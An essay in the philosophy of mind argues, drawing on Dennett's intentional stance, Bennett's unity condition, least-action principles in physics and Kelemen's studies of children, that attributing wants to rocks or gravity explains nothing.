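# Mental states and explanation: why rocks and gravity are not said to want anything

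## What it is to attribute a mental state, and to explain behaviour by one

To attribute a mental state to something is to say that it believes, wants, fears or intends something. People often attribute mental states to each other and to animals, and sometimes to cars or the weather. According to one long-standing view in the philosophy of mind, such an attribution is justified only if it explains or predicts something about the thing that would otherwise go unexplained. On this view, we have good reason to say that a person wants to stay dry, but no reason to say that a falling rock wants to reach the ground.

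Suppose a woman is about to leave her house and sees dark clouds through the window. Anyone who knows this will expect her to take an umbrella. The prediction assumes that she believes it will rain and desires to stay dry. It also assumes, usually without stating it, that she believes umbrellas keep rain off. Neither the belief about the rain nor the desire to stay dry would be enough alone. She would leave the umbrella behind if she enjoyed getting wet, or if she wanted to stay dry but had not looked outside.

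The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines belief, roughly, as the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. It need not involve doubt or reflection. Adults believe that they have heads, for example, but rarely think about it. A desire is the attitude of wanting something to be the case. Philosophers call both "propositional attitudes" because each relates a thinker to a proposition, such as that it will rain. People reason about these attitudes with very little effort, even when one attitude is about another. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party, so you predict that he will stay away. A third person who knows what you know, and knows that you like to keep track of Jay, can predict that you will expect this.

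Beliefs and desires are also about things. Philosophers call this property intentionality, a technical term that covers far more than doing something on purpose. Daniel Dennett and John Haugeland (1987) explain in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Franz Brentano, who revived the term in the 19th century, held that all mental phenomena, and no physical ones, have intentionality.

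Aboutness differs from relations such as sitting on or next to something in two ways. The object need not exist, so a person can want a two-ton diamond even if there has never been one. It also matters how someone describes the object. If I sit next to Jones, and Jones is the Mad Strangler, then I sit next to the Mad Strangler, but I can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is. Saying that a rock wants to reach the ground therefore credits it with more than movement towards the ground. It credits the rock with a state that is about the ground, and that the rock could in principle be in even if the ground were not there.

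These oddities led the logician W. V. O. Quine and several others to reject as logically incoherent every theory that relies on intentional vocabulary, and to accept only theories of pure behaviour or pure physiology. Dennett and Haugeland reply that the behavioural and physiological theories proposed so far have not shown the predictive and explanatory power needed to account for human and animal intelligence. They defend talk of beliefs by its explanatory role, meaning what an attribution explains or predicts about a thing that would otherwise be explained less well or not at all.

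Researchers can sometimes measure that role. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an experimental design with four groups of smokers. Two groups hold a correct belief about whether their cigarettes contain nicotine and two hold an incorrect one, so researchers can separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the drug. Gu and colleagues found in 2015 that believing one was getting nicotine affected cravings more than actually getting it. Anyone who knew only the chemistry of the cigarette would have predicted the cravings badly. Chemistry is a fairly weak rival to belief as an explanation, though, and a full description of the smoker's brain would be a much stronger one.

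### The physical, design and intentional stances

The same event usually has explanations at several levels. A woman's arm moves because certain muscles contract, and also because she is reaching for her umbrella. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sorts these levels into three "stances", each a strategy for predicting what a thing will do.

From the physical stance, one predicts a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online commentary on Dennett, gives the example of a rock sliding down a slope, where the laws of motion, gravitation and friction give a precise answer. Dennett calls it a dogma of the physical sciences that this strategy always works in principle, but the calculation is often infeasible in practice.

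Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physical details of a thing and assumes that it works as it was designed, or evolved, to work. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight, or whether it has brass wheels or silicon chips inside. The strategy also works for hearts and kidneys. But it covers only designed behaviour, so predicting what the clock will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires physics.

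Someone who takes the intentional stance predicts a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett (1971) introduces the stance in *Intentional Systems* with the example of a chess-playing computer, which an opponent could try to predict from any of the three stances. In principle, the opponent could trace the energy of each typed move through the circuits to the printed reply, though Dennett calls this pointless and herculean. An opponent who had the program could instead follow its instructions, and would predict the reply correctly as long as nothing broke. But the best programs were already too complex in 1971 for even their designers to predict this way. The opponent can still try to predict the reply by working out which move would be most rational, given the goals of chess, the rules and the computer's information, which might include the opponent's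 weakness for exchanging knights and bishops.

Predicting a machine's behaviour from the design stance takes less work than predicting it from physics, but it assumes that the machine works as designed, so the prediction fails if the machine malfunctions. The intentional stance saves more work but also assumes that the design is good, so a prediction can fail even when the machine works perfectly, if its poor design leads it to make a bad move. Even so, the intentional stance greatly narrows the range of likely moves. A typical chess position allows very many legal moves, but Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen have anything to be said for them.

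Different stances can be appropriate for the same system. A person can take the intentional stance toward a computer when playing against it, the design stance when improving its program, and the physical stance when repairing its hardware.

### Dennett's recipe, and his definition of a believer

Dennett describes the intentional stance as a procedure for predicting behaviour. The predictor first decides to treat the object as a rational agent. She then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. Finally, she predicts that it will do what an agent with those beliefs and desires should do.

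Dennett's predictor attributes to an agent the beliefs and desires it ought to have. For beliefs, the working rule is to attribute all the truths that bear on the agent's interests and that its experience has made available. Dennett remarks that he does not usually know the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers in a room he is sitting in, though he could easily find out, because it does not interest him. False beliefs need a special explanation. A man who believes there is a snake on the barstool may be hallucinating, but he also believes, truly, that he is in a bar and that the stool is close by. For desires, the predictor starts from a familiar list (survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain) and adds whatever the agent believes to be a means to these. She first assumes that the agent is perfectly rational, then revises downwards if it behaves less rationally than she predicted.

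Predicting what an agent will do from its beliefs requires assuming that it is rational. If it might fail to draw even obvious conclusions from its beliefs, nothing rules out its doing something stupid, and the beliefs can't be used to predict its behaviour. With the assumption, simple cases are easy to predict. In an example from Dennett's 1971 paper, a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. Everyone knows it will go towards the cheese, including people who have never seen a maze experiment.

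Attributing beliefs and desires risks circularity, because they predict behaviour only in pairs, and an interpreter can rescue almost any attribution by adjusting the other half of the pair. If the woman leaves her umbrella at home, perhaps she thinks the clouds will pass, or perhaps she likes the rain. Dennett accepts that beliefs and desires depend on each other, and says that only a few things constrain them: what a creature demonstrably needs to survive, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. These constraints are substantial for a mouse, but it is much less clear what they would be for a rock.

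Dennett defines a believer as a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. Such a system has a particular belief, such as that it will rain, if and only if the most predictive interpretation of it includes that belief. He places this definition between two familiar views. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal matter of fact, while on the other it is more like having style, and depends on what the observer is interested in. Dennett thinks that belief is perfectly objective, but that an observer can detect it only by adopting the intentional stance and seeing how well it predicts behaviour.

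### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument about rocks and gravity is short.

1. One may attribute a mental state to a thing only if doing so explains or predicts something that a non-mental description does not explain or predict as well.
2. Attributing wants to a rock, or to gravity, does no such work.
3. So attributing wants to a rock, or to gravity, is unwarranted.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 2 is about what talk of wants adds to physics in these cases, and examples can settle it. Premise 1, the explanatory test, is the philosophical part. It is difficult because "may" can mean at least three things.

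On the evidential reading, the test is a rule about what people have reason to believe. The closest source is *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), in which the philosopher Jonathan Bennett endorses a rule he finds in Dennett's work on animals: "don't attribute mentality when the facts can as well be explained without it". Applied to a rock, this rule shows that nobody has grounds for saying that it wants to fall. It does not strictly show that the rock has no wants, since it might have one that makes no difference to anything. But wants usually affect what their owners do, so the lack of any sign of one is some evidence that the rock has none.

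The stronger, constitutive reading is that passing the test is part of having a mental state, so a thing whose supposed wants explain nothing has no wants, not even hidden ones. It follows that rocks do not want anything, as most people would expect. This reading also requires a theory of what wanting is, and Dennett's definition of a believer is the obvious candidate.

Premise 1 does not match Dennett's definition exactly, however. It is stricter in one respect, and nearer to Bennett, because it requires the intentional strategy to succeed where a non-mental description does less well, while Dennett's definition requires only that the strategy succeed. Dennett comes close to the comparative version when he excludes a lectern, partly because calling it a believer yields no predictions one did not already have. Yet he accepts the thermostat as a minimal case, while granting that engineers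 understand it completely without any talk of beliefs. In another respect, premise 1 requires less. Dennett holds that predictive success is both necessary and sufficient for being a believer, but the argument about the rock needs only the claim that it is necessary. Someone could therefore accept the argument and still think that a system might pass the test without having a mind.

On the last reading, the practical one, the test is about which way of talking is useful. Dennett often seems to take this view in the 1971 paper, where he calls the decision to treat the computer as having beliefs "pragmatic" and "not intrinsically right or wrong", and adds that his definition does not say that such systems really have beliefs. On this reading, the test shows only that talking about a rock's wants does not help anyone predict the rock. The verdict could change with the purpose. An electrician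 once explained to Dennett how to protect a water pump by saying that lightning wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets "tricked" into second-best paths. If that helped Dennett protect his pump, it was an acceptable way to talk on the practical reading.

Bennett thinks the language of "stances" suggests that people are free to apply mental concepts to whatever they like, and he advises Dennett to drop it. By 1981 Dennett was himself discouraging this suggestion. He says that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance towards anything, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

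The evidential reading is the easiest of the three to accept because it doesn't require a theory of what a want is. But its conclusion is weaker than what people normally mean when they deny that rocks want things.

All three readings apply primarily to beliefs and desires, which people attribute largely to explain behaviour. Feelings such as pain raise a further question, because a feeling could conceivably exist without explaining anything its owner does. Dennett's treatment of the chess computer does not address that question, because an opponent can predict the computer's moves from its goals and information whether or not it is conscious.

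## Why saying that a rock or gravity wants something explains nothing

Suppose someone at the top of a 20 m cliff throws a stone horizontally at 5 m/s. If we take the acceleration due to gravity as 10 m/s² and ignore air resistance, the stone falls 5t² metres in t seconds, so it reaches the ground after 2 seconds. No horizontal force acts on it, so it keeps moving outward at 5 m/s and lands 10 m from the foot of the cliff. Its path is a parabola, and when the stone is x metres out from the cliff, its height is 20 − x²/5 metres.

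Now suppose we know no mechanics, only that the stone wants to reach the ground. We can predict that it will go down, which everyone already knew, but not how long it will take or where it will land. We will probably get its path wrong too, because we would expect it to take the shortest way to the ground, straight down the cliff face, and it does not.

If we amend the desire until it gives the right answers, it becomes Newton's second law, applied to a stone near the Earth's surface, with the words "wants to" added. Suppose the stone wants to gain 10 m/s of downward speed every second and to keep its sideways speed. The 2 seconds, the 10 metres and the parabola all follow from this, but they follow just as well if we delete "wants to". The amended desire also no longer involves the ground. If someone had dug a well where the stone landed, it would have kept falling.

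### Redundancy, fitting and the missing subject

The stone's desire is redundant because adding it to Newton's law yields no new predictions. On its own, this is a fairly mild objection, since a redundant claim may still be true. A panpsychist, who holds that all matter has some form of experience, could accept everything said so far.

Worse, people choose the desire after they know what the stone does. Dennett illustrates this with the lectern he was lecturing from. Someone could describe it as a fully rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and desires above all to stay there. Such an agent would stay put, as the lectern does, so the intentional stance predicts its behaviour perfectly. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because the description gives no new predictions, and also because the audience already knew it would do nothing and tailored the lectern's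 beliefs and desires to fit "in a quite unprincipled way".

The two reasons are easy to run together, but the tailoring would be a fault even if nobody had a rival explanation of the lectern's behaviour. If a porter wheels the lectern into the corridor, we need only say that it wanted a change. Nothing it could do would count against the description. The mouse in Dennett's earlier example is different, because we can see the cat and the cheese before the mouse moves, and we would be wrong if it ran to the cat. (Some philosophers have used the same freedom of interpretation to argue that a rock runs every computer program.)

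Saying what a stone wants, like saying what a lectern wants, usually explains nothing, because the want is chosen to fit what the object has already done. A stone is said to want height while it rises and to stop wanting it when it falls. If it comes to rest on a ledge, it is said to have wanted the ledge, and a helium balloon that rises is said to want the sky. Physicists also fit their laws to what they have seen, but they do not refit them for each throw. The same gravitational acceleration of 10 m/s² that gave the right answer for a stone thrown horizontally at 5 m/s implies that one thrown at 10 m/s from the same cliff will land 20 m out, again after 2 seconds. If it landed 14 m out on a still day, something would be wrong with the physics or the measurements.

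Saying that gravity wants the stone to fall has both of these faults, and it also lacks a subject that could do the wanting. Dennett's method starts with an object and works out what it ought to believe from its situation and purpose. A stone is at least an object, with a surface, and it can move and be hit. The law of gravitation is a general truth about how masses accelerate and, like the multiplication table, it doesn't do anything. The gravitational field is a better candidate because it is physically real. But it has no edge, and in Newton's physics its strength at every point depends entirely on where the masses are. Without an inside and an outside, nothing could count as information reaching the field or as the field's own behaviour in response.

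Saying that the Earth wants the stone at least names an object, but it doesn't explain the fall either. The Earth and the stone pull on each other equally hard, with a force of about 10 newtons if the stone has a mass of 1 kg. We would have to decide which of them wants the other, and no measurement of the fall would help us decide.

### Lightning

Lightning is a harder case, because talk of what lightning wants has helped someone. The electrician who told Dennett that lightning wants the best way to ground concluded that the pump could be protected by making another, better path more obvious to the lightning. Someone who knows no electrical theory can follow that advice. Dennett also mentions a similar tip, that gardeners in places with late spring storms should plant apple varieties that are "particularly cautious about concluding that it is spring". He concedes that in some of these cases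 the strategy works for the wrong reasons, but he finds it interesting that it works at all. He also doubts that anyone could separate the systems that really have beliefs from those we merely treat as having them, except by arbitrary decision.

The electrician's way of talking gives a rule that is short and easy to remember. The full physics of electrical discharge is neither, so if that were the only alternative, lightning might pass the explanatory test. A fairer comparison is with a non-mental rule of about the same length, such as "lightning tends to follow good conductors, so run one from a high point to the ground". This rule gives the same advice and is more useful to a beginner, who might not know which path lightning would find "obvious". The electrician could use the mental version only because he already knew that a "better" path meant a better conductor.

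Real desires also support many predictions besides the one that led us to attribute them. A burglar tricked by a decoy safe will be more suspicious of the next one, and may wait for a better opportunity, but lightning that struck a pump last summer will be no harder to divert this summer. Anyone who uses the electrician's rule has to know to ignore nearly all the consequences of wanting. The word "tricked" can also excuse any failure, because whatever path the lightning takes, we can say either that it was the best one or that something fooled the lightning.

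So I would narrowly class lightning with the stone, as something that doesn't want anything, though the case for lightning is stronger than the case for the lectern. Dennett's definition of a believer requires behaviour that is *voluminously* predictable from the intentional stance, and for lightning the stance gives us only one rule about conductors.

### Least action: does nature aim?

A more serious objection comes from physics. When physicists apply some of its most general principles, they start from where a thing ends up and work out how it gets there, which looks very much like explaining behaviour by a goal.

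The earliest of these principles to have real success concerned light. In a 1657 passage quoted by the physics-education programme QuarkNet (2025), Pierre de Fermat argued that "Nature always acts by the easiest means", by which he meant in the shortest time. He showed that this one assumption covers straight-line travel, reflection and refraction. *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics* (Glick, 2023) explains that light bends on entering water for the same reason that a lifeguard should not head straight for a drowning swimmer. She runs faster than she swims, so she arrives soonest by covering some extra distance on the sand. Finding the quickest route for light between a point in the air and a point in the water gives the correct law of refraction, in which the ratio of light's speeds in air and water determines how the two angles are related.

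In 1744 Pierre Louis Maupertuis extended the idea to mechanics. *Mathematizing Metaphysics* (Veldman 2023) reports his claim that the Creator had assigned Nature the end of carrying out its processes as efficiently as possible, by using the least "action". Action is a body's mass times its speed times the distance it covers, added up along the path. Maupertuis called it the true expense of Nature. Leonhard Euler, who had probably found an equivalent principle slightly earlier, hoped that an inquiry into final causes would explain the principle.

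William Rowan Hamilton's modern version defines action differently, as kinetic energy minus potential energy, added up over the time of travel. Suppose the stone from the cliff has a mass of 1 kg, and take as given that it starts at the top and is on the ground 10 m out 2 seconds later. If it went in a straight line at a steady speed, its action would be −75 joule-seconds. Along the parabola, its action is about −108. (The minus signs do not matter, because they depend on the height from which we count potential energy.) Every other path between those end points in that time also has a higher action than the parabola. The stone might seem to have surveyed all the paths and picked the one with the lowest action. Richard Feynman raised the same puzzle about light when he asked, "Does it smell the nearby paths"?

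It doesn't need to, and a little calculus shows why. Take any path, and alter the stone's height at each moment by a small amount d, which must be zero at the start and the end because the end points are given. To a first approximation, the action changes by

−m ∫ (a + g) d dt,

where m is the stone's mass, a is its upward acceleration at each moment and g is the 10 m/s² due to gravity. Physicists call the action "stationary" when this first-order change is zero for every possible alteration. That can happen only if a = −g at every moment, and this is Newton's law for a falling stone. (Doing the same with the sideways motion shows that the sideways speed must be constant.) The condition on the whole flight is therefore the same as a condition on each instant of it. A stone that accelerates downwards at 10 m/s² from one moment to the next will end up on the path of least action without anything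 having compared the alternatives.

Glick notes that this correspondence with Newton's laws holds under a wide range of conditions. Because of it, Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who put the principle of least action at the centre of mechanics in 1788, viewed the principle as "a simple and general result of the laws of mechanics" and not as a metaphysical principle. Saying that the stone wants to minimise action is therefore as redundant as saying that it wants to accelerate.

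A defender of purposes could reply that if the two descriptions always agree, there is no reason to treat Newton's as the explanation and least action as the by-product. Some philosophers have looked to quantum theory to settle this. In Feynman's version of the theory, every possible path contributes to the probability of the outcome, and for large objects the contributions cancel out except near the path where the action is stationary. Yemima Ben-Menahem argued in 2018 that this defeats the purposive interpretation. Glick is not convinced, partly because Feynman's paths run through an abstract space of configurations, and it is unclear that anything physical travels along them and interferes. He thinks least action may well be an explanation in its own right. But he compares it to the conservation of energy, which limits what any physical process can do, whatever the detailed laws turn out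 to be, and which few people take as evidence that objects want anything.

Glick also observes that these explanations take the end point as a premise. To apply Fermat's principle, we pick a spot in the water and then ask which way the light went to get there, so the principle doesn't show that the light was trying to reach that spot. I think this is the most damaging reply in the case of the stone. To calculate the path of least action, we had to put in the 10 metres and the 2 seconds, which the stone's desire to reach the ground was supposed to explain. We could also have chosen an earlier end point. After 1 second the stone is 5 m out and 15 m up, and the path of least action from the cliff to that point is the first part of the same parabola. So if the calculation shows that the stone aims at the ground, it also shows that the stone aims at every point on the way there.

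#### Stationary, not always least

The name "least action" is also misleading. The laws of motion guarantee only that the action is stationary, and a stationary value need not be the lowest. Gray and Taylor (2007), in *When action is not least*, work out when it is. In uniform gravity, the action of the stone's true path is a minimum however long the flight. The action is also a minimum for sufficiently short paths under any forces. But for longer paths in most systems it is a saddle point, lower than on some neighbouring paths and higher than on others. For a weight bouncing on a spring, this happens after half a cycle.

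Gray and Taylor explain saddle points with a rubber band on a slippery globe. A band stretched from the north pole along a line of longitude, stopping before the south pole, snaps back if you push it aside, because it is already as short as it can be. A band that runs past the south pole and partway up the other side still recovers from a small local kink, but if you pull the whole band to one side, it slides round the globe to a shorter route. Gray and Taylor also correct a common mistake, which Lagrange made too, by showing that the action is never a true maximum, because adding enough wiggles to a path always increases the action.

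Veldman recounts that Maupertuis's critics found in the 1750s that light reflecting off a deeply curved concave mirror can take a longer route than it would by reflecting at any neighbouring point. (This is consistent with Gray and Taylor, because the route is a maximum only among paths with a single bounce and straight sides.) Since the light stays in one medium, the longer route also takes more time. This counts against Glick's remark that light's path is optimal in a clear sense under Fermat's principle, even if it is not under the principle of least action.

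Veldman argues that defenders of the purposive interpretation could have answered the mirror example by saying that Nature minimises action whenever a minimum exists, or that it always tends towards a minimum but sometimes fails to reach it. In Veldman's account, the interpretation failed because Maupertuis needed action to be a budget, to be minimised, and to govern everything, and these requirements could not all be met mathematically. Euler noticed that action has no meaningful zero, which is strange for a budget. Simple algebra turns action into a running total of mass times speed squared, which Leibniz had said was conserved, so it was unclear whether Nature was saving something or just keeping it constant. Maupertuis also had to write separate versions of the principle for light, for collisions and for bodies at rest.

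Much of this is the lectern's problem on a larger scale. Even the success with refraction is less impressive because two incompatible accounts of what Nature wants to save were fitted to the same known result. Fermat said that Nature saves time, and his derivation needed light to travel more slowly in water than in air. Maupertuis wrongly believed that light travels faster in denser media, so he said that Nature saves action, and he too obtained the law of refraction. A century later, Hippolyte Fizeau and Léon Foucault settled the question by measuring the speed of light in different substances, which showed that Fermat was right about the speeds.

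### Aristotle's natural places

According to Aristotle, heavy bodies fall because earth, the element they are made of, tends to return to its natural place at the centre of the universe. This explanation is teleological, meaning that it appeals to an end or purpose. People sometimes take it to mean that stones want to fall but, as Glick stresses, it doesn't attribute intentions or a mind to the stone. Something can have an end without having a desire. For example, a biologist can say that the heart is for pumping blood without implying that the heart wants anything.

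The explanatory test as stated applies only to mental states, so Aristotle's physics does not fail it. His theory was also much better than attributing beliefs to a lectern, because it specified the end in advance and covered every heavy body. Observation could therefore count against it, and eventually did. His theory also predicts that the stone will keep falling down the well, since its end is the centre of the universe and not the ground. But like the desire attributed to the stone at the beginning, it gives the direction of the fall but not the 2 seconds or the parabola.

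Aristotle's ends also differ from anything in the principle of least action. He held that an end must be what is best, not merely what comes last, and there is nothing especially good about the point where a light ray stops. Glick suggests that if light has an end at all, it would have to be a feature of the ray's whole path, not a later state it is moving toward.

### Why purposes come so easily

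Kelemen (1999), in *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, provides some evidence about why people keep finding these explanations attractive when they achieve so little. She showed 48 American schoolchildren and 16 undergraduates pictures of unfamiliar prehistoric animals and of nonliving things from the animals' habitats (a pointy rock, a still pond, a grainy sand dune and a green stone). She asked why each feature was there and offered two answers, though participants could also suggest their own. For the rock, the physical answer was that bits of stuff had piled up over a long time. The other answer gave a purpose. Half the participants heard that the rock was pointy so that animals wouldn't sit on it and smash it, and the other half heard that animals could then scratch themselves on it.

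In an earlier experiment by Frank Keil, second graders preferred to explain the colour of plants by its purpose but the colour of emeralds by physical causes, which suggested that children limit purposes to living things much as adults do. Kelemen thought that Keil's phrases, such as "it helps there be more of them", sounded odd when applied to a stone. She used a neutral "so that" instead and got a very different result.

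She ran a second study with 64 new participants to check that the children had not treated the questions as make-believe. This time she first explained how scientists think clouds form, in purely physical terms, and told the participants to think like a scientist. The table shows how often each group chose the purpose when answering questions about nonliving things.

| Group | Study 1 | Study 2, after the cloud lesson |
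| --- | --- | --- |
| First graders (about 7) | 71% | 68% |
| Second graders (about 8) | 75% | 72% |
| Fourth graders (about 10) | 57% | 44% |
| Undergraduates | 11% | 11% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The cloud lesson made no statistically significant difference overall, although the fourth graders who received it showed no clear preference. In Study 1, 15 of the 16 second graders chose a purpose for at least two of the four nonliving things, while 11 of the 16 adults never chose one.

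These groups were small, and a child who chose one of two prepared answers might not have volunteered it. Children can also think that a rock has a purpose without thinking that it wants anything. A child who thinks that rocks are pointy so that animals can scratch on them may well think that somebody made them that way. The answers about self-protection come closer to attributing a desire to the rock, and Kelemen calls the first graders' preference for these in Study 1 "somewhat animistic", but that preference did not reappear in Study 2.

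Kelemen suggests that explaining things by their purposes develops from explaining people by their intentions. Infants treat agents as having goals by about 12 months, and most of the objects around them, such as spoons, are there because somebody uses them. When children have no better explanation for a rock, they may fall back on the kind they know best. She says that her results do not establish this, and that it is not yet known whether children in all cultures respond in the same way.

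The argument about rocks does not depend much on which account of the children is correct. Where an intuition comes from cannot show that it is false. But in about 70% of their answers, the younger children gave purposes to ponds and sand dunes, which have good physical explanations and show no sign of a purpose. People would evidently find such explanations appealing whether or not the purposes existed, so feeling that it is natural to say a stone wants to fall is very weak evidence that it does. It feels equally natural to say that a mouse wants cheese, but that feeling is also weak evidence, and the case for the mouse's desire depends on what the mouse does.

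## Flexible behaviour, and what beliefs and desires add to its explanation

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compared how iron filings move towards a magnet with how Romeo moves towards Juliet. If nothing is in the way, both take a nearly straight line. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there. If a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds another way past it. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely".

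The stone that falls from the cliff is like the filings. Suppose it lands on a ledge halfway down. It will stay there for as long as the ledge holds, even though the way to the ground is clear just to one side. Physics predicts this, because the ledge pushes up on the stone as hard as gravity pulls it down. Attributing a desire for the ground to the stone is worse than redundant here, because it would lead us to expect the stone to move. We could add that the stone doesn't know about the edge, but then we would be choosing its beliefs to fit its behaviour, as Dennett did with the lectern. A thirsty goat on the same ledge, with a stream below, would look for a path and might climb up first to get down.

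Romeo and the goat behave flexibly, reaching the same end by different means as circumstances change. These means may have no physical description in common. Climbing a wall and bribing a gatekeeper use different muscles, and we group them together only because either would bring Romeo to Juliet.

### Bennett's unity condition

Jonathan Bennett turned this contrast into a rule, which he calls the unity condition. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, holds that a system has genuine beliefs and desires only if some class of its behaviour meets two requirements:

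1. The class falls under a single intentional account. There is one kind of goal, and on each occasion the system did what it did because it thought that this was the way to reach that goal.
2. The class does not fall under any one mechanistic generalisation.

Bennett calls a generalisation mechanistic if all its inputs are of one sensory kind and all its outputs are of one motor kind. A whiff of ammonia is a sensory kind, and bending the left foreleg is a motor kind. "Evidence of food nearby" is not a sensory kind, because the evidence might be a smell, a sound or a footprint. "Doing something likely to get food" is not a motor kind either. Sensory kinds depend on how things strike the animal, not us. A dog that barks whenever another animal is frightened may be reacting to the same smell each time, even if we see nothing in common between the occasions except fear.

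Bennett illustrates the condition with an imaginary animal that lives in water. Whenever it picks up a trace of a certain chemical, it waves its tentacles and then brings them towards its mouth. We can predict these movements from the chemical alone. Saying that the animal wants food and thinks waving will get some would also give correct predictions, but only the same ones. Another animal might have got food at different times by running, swimming, climbing and killing, in response to various smells and sounds. These episodes share no stimulus or movement. All they have in common is that the animal could do something to get food and did it. Without mentioning food, we could only list the episodes separately.

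The condition is a matter of degree. It rules out beliefs and desires where one mechanism produces the whole pattern of behaviour, supports them strongly where thousands of mechanisms do, and supports them more weakly in between. Bennett thinks this fits what people ordinarily say. A chameleon that flicks out its tongue seems to want the fly. If we then discovered a simple causal link between where the fly is and where the tongue goes, Bennett expects that a thoughtful person would respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" He counts this as one mechanism, even though the flies appear in many places and the tongue moves in many directions, because only a few parameters change. He excludes the thermostat for a similar reason.

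Donald Davidson took Bennett to be saying that a creature could lose its beliefs when somebody discovered how it worked. Bennett replied that his condition depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows about it. Where a single mechanism accounts for the whole pattern, he says, the intentional account is false. This is close to the constitutive reading of the explanatory test, although Bennett claims only that the condition is necessary for having beliefs and desires.

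Christopher Peacocke also objects that a creature with only one way of catching flies could surely still want flies. Bennett answers that such a creature satisfies the condition if it makes the same movement in response to a wide variety of clues. If one kind of stimulus always produces the movement, he sees no strong reason to attribute a want. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Bennett (1990) describes an animal that gives the same warning call in response to many different kinds of evidence of a predator. The reverse case, in which one unvarying smell leads the animal to run, climb or dig as appropriate, would be "magic", because the animal would have no way to tell which movement to make.

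The phrase "one mechanism" is the vaguest part of the condition. A brain is in some sense a single mechanism, and Bennett allows that two mechanisms might share most of their matter. Anyone can also join a thousand separate rules with "or" and call them one rule. To exclude this, Bennett has to limit how complicated a single mechanistic generalisation may be, but he says only that it may have a "small number" of adjustable parameters. The stone on the ledge is still a clear case, though many others are borderline.

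### Allowing for mistakes

So far the food-getting animal has always been right about where the food is, but real animals make mistakes. A fox may dig at a rustle that turns out to be leaves in the wind, and we would still want to say that it was after a mouse. But nothing the fox could do there would get it food, so its digging does not fit the pattern as described.

Bennett amends the pattern by introducing a "comparison set" for each episode. This set contains the situations that are relevantly similar to the actual one, given the animal's senses, and in which the animal can do something to get food. The animal's movement need only be one that would probably get it food in those situations. For the fox, the set includes situations in which a mouse makes the same rustle. Digging would probably catch the mouse in those situations, so digging at the leaves fits the pattern after all.

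Beliefs add to an explanation of a fox's behaviour because the fox can be mistaken or ignorant about mice. If it never were, it would believe that a mouse was under the leaves exactly when one was. We could then predict its behaviour from the positions of the mice, and mentioning its beliefs would add nothing. But when the fox falsely believes that a mouse is under the leaves, it digs there even though the mice are elsewhere, so their positions no longer predict where it digs.

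It can be unclear whether an animal has made a mistake. Bennett imagines one that snaps at flies and sometimes swallows a fly-sized piece of bark blown past by the wind. It may always think it is getting a fly, in which case it is sometimes wrong, or it may think only that it is getting something small and dark, in which case it is always right. Dennett would decide by asking why natural selection favoured the behaviour. Bennett thinks we can often decide by watching what else the animal does. If it also catches flies in other ways but ignores bark it meets elsewhere, that is evidence that it wants flies and mistook the bark for one.

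"Relevantly similar" could be used to explain away anything, as "tricked" was with lightning. We can prevent this by finding out independently what an animal can tell apart. If we play the fox recordings of mice and of leaves, and it treats them differently, we can no longer explain its mistake by saying that the leaves sounded like a mouse. A stone has no senses, so nothing determines which situations are similar from its point of view.

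Bennett uses the senses in the same way to answer the worry that pairing beliefs with desires is circular. If any pairing were allowed, we could say that an animal climbed a tree because it wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire up there. To rule this out, Bennett requires that an animal's beliefs depend in a regular way on what it senses, and that its basic desires stay the same, change slowly, or change for reasons we can observe, such as a large meal. An animal that wanted warmth should seek warm places on other days, and one that thought there was a fire should have seen or smelled something like smoke.

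### Why the pattern must not be a coincidence

A pattern can fit everything an animal has done and still give us no basis for predicting what it will do next. In Bennett's example, a man called Joe hates about forty of the cities he knows, and these happen to be the only ones he knows that have a ward system of local government. He hates each city for a different reason, and the link with wards is a coincidence. The generalisation about wards is true, but it does not explain why Joe hates any one of these cities, such as Detroit, or give us reason to expect him to hate the next city with wards that he visits.

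An animal could in theory be like Joe and contain many separate mechanisms that each happened to get it food. The fact that it had run and climbed for food would then be no evidence that it would dig for food. Bennett describes two ways the pattern could be more than a coincidence. The animal may have inherited the mechanisms because they got food for its ancestors, in which case it has probably inherited others that do the same. Or it may be able to learn which movements get food, in which case it has probably learned some that we have not seen. He thinks either would be enough, although real animals with such complex behaviour almost certainly have both.

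### Counting the connections

Psychologists developed a similar idea, partly through experiments on hungry and thirsty rats. They used the term "intervening variable" for an unobserved state that they posited between observable causes and observable effects. They disagreed about what such a state was. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) noted that the psychologist Clark Hull used "intervening variables", "symbolic constructs" and "hypothetical entities" as roughly equivalent terms, though the first two could be just ways of summarising observations and the last sounds like something inside the rat.

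Neal Miller's example was thirst. A rat drinks more after going without water, eating dry food, or being injected with salt solution. The same three treatments make it press a bar more often for water and tolerate more bitter quinine in the water. If we connect each of the three causes directly to each of the three effects, we need nine connections. If we say instead that each cause makes the rat thirsty, and that thirst produces each effect, we need only six.

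In general, connecting m inputs directly to n outputs takes m × n links, while going through one inner state takes m + n.

| Inputs | Outputs | Direct links | Links through one inner state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

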